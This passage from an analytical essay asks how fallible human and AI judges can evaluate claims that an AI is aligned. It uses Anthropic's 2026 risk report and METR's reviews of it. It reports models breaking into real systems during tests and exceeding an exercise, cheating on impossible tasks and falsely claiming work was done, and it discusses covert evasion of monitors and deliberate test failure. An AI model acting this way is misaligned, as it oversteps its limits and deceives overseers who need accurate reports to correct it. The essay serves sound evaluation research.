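The other strategy appeals to what causes a model's output, either how it was trained or how it computes. One version holds that these causes explain the model's behavior without a mind. For example, a model talks about reasoning because its training text was full of people reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that one explanation can replace the other only if the two compete. The firing of nerve cells explains why a woman reaches for a glass, but she may still have wanted a drink. Predicting the next token can also include reasoning. To complete "All men are mortal,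 Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system may have to do some logic. And because "it predicts the next token" fits whatever a model does, it doesn't help us predict what the model will do next.

Another version of the argument says that a model's origin rules out its having a mind. Critics have argued, for example, that models can't understand language because nobody in their training ever shared thoughts with a listener. These critics have to show both that understanding requires this kind of history and that models have nothing equivalent. Grzankowski and colleagues think cognitive science is too young to settle what capacities like understanding require. They add that a model may well learn to represent what people have in mind, particularly when its training rewards it for satisfying them.

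They concede that learning from text in which people describe conscious experiences plausibly explains why models describe such experiences, even if the models have none. The same seems true of what models say about their values. If developers reward a model for saying that it cares about honesty, it will say so whether or not it acts honestly when nobody is checking, so the statement is very weak evidence of its honesty.

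Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people can reasonably credit models with beliefs and desires in a thin sense, but should be more cautious about consciousness and moral agency, which seem to require much more. An alignment claim requires more than a few thin beliefs and desires, though not moral agency, because what the model wants and how steadily it acts on that are in doubt.

### What parity leaves unproved

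Human experts also follow patterns, so "it is only pattern matching" is a bad argument against the claim that an AI is aligned. Rebutting that argument adds no support for the claim. People choose a surgeon because her patients tend to recover, not because her skill is no more mechanical than other people's.

The similarity between human expertise and AI pattern-matching is also a reason for caution. If a model's good conduct is the same kind of pattern-following as human expertise, we should expect it to be similarly weak in unfamiliar cases. The important question is therefore whether its good behaviour holds up in situations unlike those it was trained on.

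Existing tests don't answer this very well. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) find that tests of moral competence rely too much on ready-made scenarios in which the morally important features stand out. The tests also score verdicts more than reasoning, and don't properly check whether a model notices that it needs more information. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly doubt that a model shows the reasoning it would need in real use just by matching human judgements.

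A test question might be whether a nurse should report a colleague who falsified a patient's dose. Almost any model will say yes. An AI agent at work might instead come across the false dose in row 400 of a spreadsheet it was told to reformat, with nothing marking it as a moral problem. According to UAB, one author's university, the *Nature* paper argues that proof of moral competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale, but that current methods can't provide that proof.

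People also behave badly in new situations, but we know more about what to expect from them. When a person takes a driving test, the examiner can assume that the candidate recognises a child in the road and is afraid of crashing. A driverless car that completed the same route without a mistake would show much less, because the examiner couldn't make either assumption. People and models may differ in several ways that affect how much a good result proves.

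Experience is one of them. People learn about harm partly by being hurt and by living with those they have hurt. Buckner points out that human learning draws on many signals at once, including fatigue, anxiety, injury and embarrassment, and suggests that AI researchers should add more such signals to their models. A person who finds a way to satisfy one of these signals will often trigger another. But a model has the advantage of having read about far more situations than anyone could live through.

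Incentives differ too. Children want approval, and some learn to get it by deceiving their parents. But parents learn to recognize their children's tricks, whereas training may reward a model thousands of times for the same trick because the judge never learns to recognize it.

We also trust people partly because others can hold them to account. An accountant who is tempted to steal may stay honest because she could lose her licence or go to prison. A company can retrain or withdraw a model, and a court can fine the company, but nobody knows whether the prospect of this would restrain the model in the same way. Much of what looks like good character in people may be the effect of institutions that were designed for people.

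Finally, a weakness in a model is present in every copy, so anyone who discovers it can exploit it everywhere, whereas one accountant's weakness for flattery affects only her own clients. But developers can put a model through the same temptation 10,000 times with small variations while examining its internal activity, which is more thorough than any test an employer could give an accountant. The same test result can therefore be much stronger evidence about a model than about a person, or the reverse, though these differences don't show that models are less trustworthy than people.

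### Crediting an AI with too much

People can be unfair to machines, but they also readily see minds where there are none, as some users did when they took ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, for a therapist. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) discusses a rule that he finds in the work of several critics of AI and that is meant to guard against this error. Under the rule, passing a behavioural test is evidence that an AI has an ability only if there is also a theoretical reason to think it does, such as a design feature that the ability requires.

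Rushing accepts that the bias is real but rejects the rule, because it has an absurd consequence. Suppose that a model with the required feature has a 90 per cent chance of having the ability if it passes the test and a 70 per cent chance if it fails. Without the feature, the chances are 30 and 10 per cent. Passing is a good sign in both cases. But the rule also says that if we don't know whether the model has the feature, passing tells us nothing, so the overall chance must be the same either way, say 50 per cent. The sums then work out only if a third of the models that pass have the feature, and two-thirds of those that fail:

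- pass: ⅓ × 90 + ⅔ × 30 = 50
- fail: ⅔ × 70 + ⅓ × 10 = 50

Failing the test would therefore be evidence that a model has the feature needed for the ability. In Rushing's example, we would have to become more confident that a rubbish bin connects words with the world after it fails to answer our questions.

A weaker rule would count behaviour as very slight evidence. Rushing argues that this rule usually leads to the same absurdity, and avoids it only when the behaviour was very likely to occur anyway. He objects that sophisticated behaviour is rare in the world. But good behaviour isn't rare among chatbots, since developers train them to produce it, so the weaker rule may be about right for an alignment claim that rests on ordinary tests.

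Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and she gives it a test. An aligned model would certainly pass, and a misaligned one would pass 90 per cent of the time because its training rewarded passing. If the model passes, the evaluator should be only 53 per cent confident that it is aligned. If it fails, she can be sure that it is misaligned. With a less familiar test, which a misaligned model would pass only 30 per cent of the time, a pass should raise her confidence to 77 per cent.

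This fits Rushing's own advice to ask how a piece of behaviour was probably produced, and to revise our theories when a system does something they didn't predict. He deliberately sets aside models that recognise a test and behave well to pass it. Such models are the hardest case for alignment, because they might pass the unfamiliar test as well.

### Does the deflationary view undermine itself?

A critic can also apply the deflationary view to the people who hold it. If human judgement is unreliable, then so is their judgement that it is unreliable, and there seems to be no reason to believe them.

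If people use the strong form of the view, that all human thought is pattern matching, to discredit human judgement in general, they also undermine their own grounds for believing that conclusion. Their argument requires that pattern matching can't be trusted where people haven't had good feedback, and they haven't had good feedback on a theory of all human thought. They can't appeal to careful reasoning as an independent check either, because on their view that is pattern matching too.

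They might reply that measurement, written proofs and criticism from rivals make some pattern matching reliable, even about difficult subjects. That is reasonable, but it gives up the general attack on human judgement. It leaves only the claim that people judge well under some conditions and badly under others, which for oversight is the same as the moderate form.

The moderate form survives because its evidence comes mostly from tasks whose answers anyone can check. In the memory experiment, the experimenter has the list and can see that "sleep" isn't on it. In the choice blindness studies, the researchers have a record of which photograph each person chose. People who commit the conjunction fallacy judge that two things are more likely to both be true than one of them is to be true. That is impossible, because whenever both are true, each one is.

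Reading a list and following a short proof also require human judgement, but of a kind that the moderate form counts as reliable. People discover optical illusions in much the same way. Two lines look unequal, but measuring them shows that they are the same length. People still accept the measurement, even though they read the ruler with the same eyes that misjudged the lines.

The objection has more force against predictions about tasks that nobody can check yet. For example, there is no list of correct answers to show whether people can tell if an advanced AI's alignment research is sound. Anyone who predicts that people will judge this research badly should be somewhat cautious, because the case is unfamiliar and there is little feedback. The same applies to anyone who predicts that people will judge it well.

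## How should a claim that an AI is aligned be judged if the judges are fallible?

Companies have to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use, though nobody has a list of correct answers to check the decision against. On 14 August 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published one such decision, in which it judged the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its models to be low as of 15 July. In February it had rated the risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

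METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the rating in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

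METR's agreement therefore gives very little support to the claim that the models are aligned, since a misaligned model can also pose little risk if it is prevented from doing harm.

The agreement also adds less than a separate investigation would. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they would have missed anything it left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. METR saw examples that were missing from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outside reader would therefore probably have been too optimistic.

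### The judgements behind "low"

The definition of misalignment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) depends on human judgement. A computation inside a model, observable or not, is misaligned if it could influence the output and "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would object to it, for example as unethical or illegal. Nobody can consult such a person, so evaluators have to estimate from outward signs whether that person would object.

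Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then supports the rating with eight claims. The most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. This claim rests on evidence that models seem to be bad at disguising their actions, at misbehaving only at well-chosen moments, and at reasoning without writing it down. Evaluators can test this by asking a model to do these things. If it succeeds, the claim is wrong, but if it fails, it may either lack the ability or have recognised the test and failed on purpose. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities and of more awareness of tests among the limitations of its case.

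Several other claims depend on this one. Anthropic considers severe, widespread misalignment very unlikely, partly because its alignment tests and its experience with earlier models have shown no sign of it. That is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. Mowshowitz also objects to the claim that harm from unknown, widespread misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to notice it, so it is odd to expect the company to contain the damage.

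The judgement that monitoring would catch bad behaviour is easier to check, and events in 2026 tested it. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident.

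Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but with only four incidents, a search that missed three in ten would still find them all about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a search that found one may have been unusually likely to find the rest. Planting a few hundred fake incidents of different kinds would give a much better estimate of what the search misses.

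People can be wrong for a long time about even simple facts, such as whether a safeguard is running. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Those filters guard against a different danger than misalignment, but the lapse is relevant because checking whether a filter is on requires no special insight into AI.

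Anthropic's list of threats is harder to test. Anthropic lists eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or secretly undermining safety research, and claims that the list is sufficient. Mowshowitz replies that having answers to these eight dangers is little evidence that the company could handle a ninth, because it prepared its answers with those eight in mind. He points to the events at OpenAI that led up to the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks most of the harm was a side effect of the models pursuing other goals, whereas Anthropic's list concentrates on deliberate harm.

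Evaluators can use surprises like these to correct a list of threats, preferably while the surprises are still small. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model on a security exercise, the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, too late to inform the August rating or METR's review.

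Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is almost useless as a check on the overall rating. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 99 per cent on the first estimate and 90 per cent on the second. After such a year, someone who initially found the two estimates equally plausible should be only 52 per cent confident in the lower one.

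METR's main reason, limited capability, is one of the easier judgements to test, because evaluators can set tasks and score them. But it goes out of date as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

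METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A rating that depends on what models can't do should be valid only until a set date.

### When AI systems do the safety research

Developers increasingly want AI agents to produce the evidence for ratings like Anthropic's. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

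One reason is that developers train the agents on human approval. Suppose a batch of AI-written papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They find 74 and miss 26. If training then removes exactly the errors they caught, the next batch contains 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, of which reviewers find 9 and miss 17.

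Training has improved the research, because fewer errors get past review. But it has also made the reviewers' estimate of the research's quality much less accurate, because reviewers who believe they still catch 74 per cent of errors will conclude that only about three remain. If training also taught the agents to replace obvious errors with subtle ones, the number of undetected errors could rise too.

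AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might never check the file names. Agents can also write more papers than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. If agents design the measures of alignment too, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that tries to improve scores on it.

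Even if every paper is sound, someone still has to combine their findings. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper has an 80 per cent chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 40 per cent chance if it is scheming. An evaluator who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is scheming, sees ten reassuring results and treats them as independent will lower that chance to about 1 in 1,000.

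Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming model would look just as reassuring as a safe one. The same ten results should then leave the evaluator with about a 9 per cent chance of scheming. A thousand more papers built on the same theory wouldn't lower that figure noticeably. The evaluator would be wrong to count the theory's support ten times, even though each paper contains no mistake as long as it states its assumption.

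If an evaluator knows that several papers rely on the same theory, she can account for that when she combines their results. But papers can also depend on one another in ways that comparing them two at a time doesn't reveal, and these dependencies can change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time. An agent could make the results easier to combine by picking out the few papers that matter, but the evaluator would then have to trust the agent's choice.

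### Does it matter that people make these mistakes too?

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains undetected systematic errors, which is a good reason not to treat it as the safe alternative. Human alignment researchers also share theories, favour results that colleagues find convincing and get little feedback about whether their conclusions hold for more powerful systems. An AI that made far fewer mistakes might be the better researcher even if its remaining mistakes were harder to find.

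That AI mistakes are unfamiliar could also be an advantage. If people and AI agents make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's, as long as reviewers learn what AI mistakes look like. That may be getting easier in some respects, because current models often reveal misbehaviour in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways.

But the reply only compares two ways of doing research. A company about to release a powerful system needs its safety assessment to be right, and if it is wrong, it doesn't help that human researchers would have made the same mistake. Reviewers also have long experience of how human papers go wrong but much less with papers by AI agents, and each new generation may make different mistakes.

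Bowkis and colleagues argue that there is a difference but don't measure it, so nobody yet knows how large it is. They suggest ways to find out. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to catch them. Researchers could also give agents the notes from a finished project whose results are too recent to be in the agents' training data, and check whether the agents reach the right conclusion.

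### Evidence that relies less on judgement

Both tests work because somebody knows the answer. Kinds of evidence differ in how much they rely on people's unaided judgement and in how easily people can spot a mistake.

| Kind of evidence | What people still have to judge | What would reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the formal statement says what they meant, and whether it fits the real system | Someone rereads the definitions, or the system does what the proof seemed to rule out |
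| Test with known answers | Whether the test is enough like real use | The answers themselves, for the test; failures in use, for everything else |
| Prediction made in advance | Which prediction would distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one | The predicted result doesn't happen |
| Expert review | Whether the reasoning is sound and the evidence complete | Another expert finds a flaw, or new evidence appears |
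| General impression | Almost everything | Usually nothing, until something goes wrong |

Some mathematicians write their proofs as code so that a computer can formally check them. Lean, one program that does this, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote it or how confident or elegant it sounds.

Reviewers may miss a sign error halfway through a long proof, but Lean would reject a complete formal proof with such an error in one of its steps. Even without Lean, once someone points out the wrong sign, experts can easily agree that it is wrong, without waiting for a disaster to show it.

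Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a valve keeps every tank of a certain type from overflowing, but accidentally describes a type of tank that can't exist. The theorem is then true because there are no such tanks to overflow, so Lean will accept a proof of it. Mathematicians can usually catch this by reading the statement carefully, which takes far less work than checking the proof. They also have to decide whether the theorem answers the original question and whether the answer matters.

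These remaining judgements are much harder for alignment. Mathematicians have a precise definition of a prime number, but nobody has one for honesty or for acting against a user's interests. Formal proofs are more promising for the software around a model, such as the barriers that keep it off the internet. Even there, someone has to check that the proof describes the system in use. In Anthropic's security tests, a correct proof that the intended set-up was sealed would not have stopped the models from reaching the internet, because someone had built a different set-up.

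Evaluators can make predictions in advance without a formal definition of alignment, and doing so stops them from explaining away whatever they find. Before testing a new model, they could write down how often they expect it to cheat when a task is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite such figures for earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 per cent of samples. A team that repeatedly predicted such figures well would have shown some understanding of its models. Its record would be weaker evidence about how a model behaves when it has a real chance to gain power, because nobody can safely arrange that situation.

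Expert review relies heavily on judgement, but it at least opens the reasoning to criticism. Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The evidence about the models' capabilities came mainly from a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) later said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

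The survey records little more than general impressions. Anthropic's staff know its models well, so their opinion of how useful a model is at work deserves some weight. But they use similar tools, talk to one another and have the same employer, so 16 similar answers from them are much weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be. The review was valuable mostly because METR asked what the conclusion depended on, and a reader can check the answer without trusting METR's impression of the models.

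### Can AI judges replace the human ones?

AI judges don't get tired, and they can read 9.2 million transcripts. But they have biases of their own, including a tendency to rate their own output higher than work by people or other models.

A model can overrate its own work without anything like vanity, because it writes and grades with the same learned idea of what good work looks like. If it doesn't recognise a weak argument as weak, it may both write the argument and give it a high mark. Averaging many verdicts from the same model wouldn't remove this bias. Researchers can detect it where they have a reliable grade from another source, but nobody has one for much alignment research.

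Bowkis and colleagues note that models can recognise authorship from subtle clues, so hiding who wrote the work may not prevent bias. A judge from another developer would probably be less biased towards the work, though panels of different models still share many errors. Developers should measure how often any model judge catches planted flaws before they rely on its approval.

An AI's criticism of its own developer's case can still be useful. Anthropic included Claude's review of the risk assessment in the report. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that training may have shaped the models to do well on the measures Anthropic uses to assess alignment. People can investigate a specific objection like this even if they distrust the reviewer. Approval from the same model would count for less, because a biased judge would probably approve anyway.

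### Making the claim easier to refute

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who proposed the sandwiching test and now works on METR's investigations, thinks outside evaluators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of what the evidence meant. They could also see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

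Companies have a reason to withhold evidence, since it may help their competitors. In METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore had to rely on METR's judgement where other opinions would have been most useful.

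Anthropic could make a claim like its August rating much easier to test without publishing everything. It could state what share of planted incidents its monitoring catches, how often a model succeeds when researchers ask it to evade that monitoring, and what score on a capability test would require Anthropic to withdraw the rating. Outside evaluators could plant their own incidents and try their own evasions. People would still have to judge whether the results justify the word "low". But if a new model reached the stated score, Anthropic would have to withdraw the rating and make its case again, even if nothing had gone wrong.
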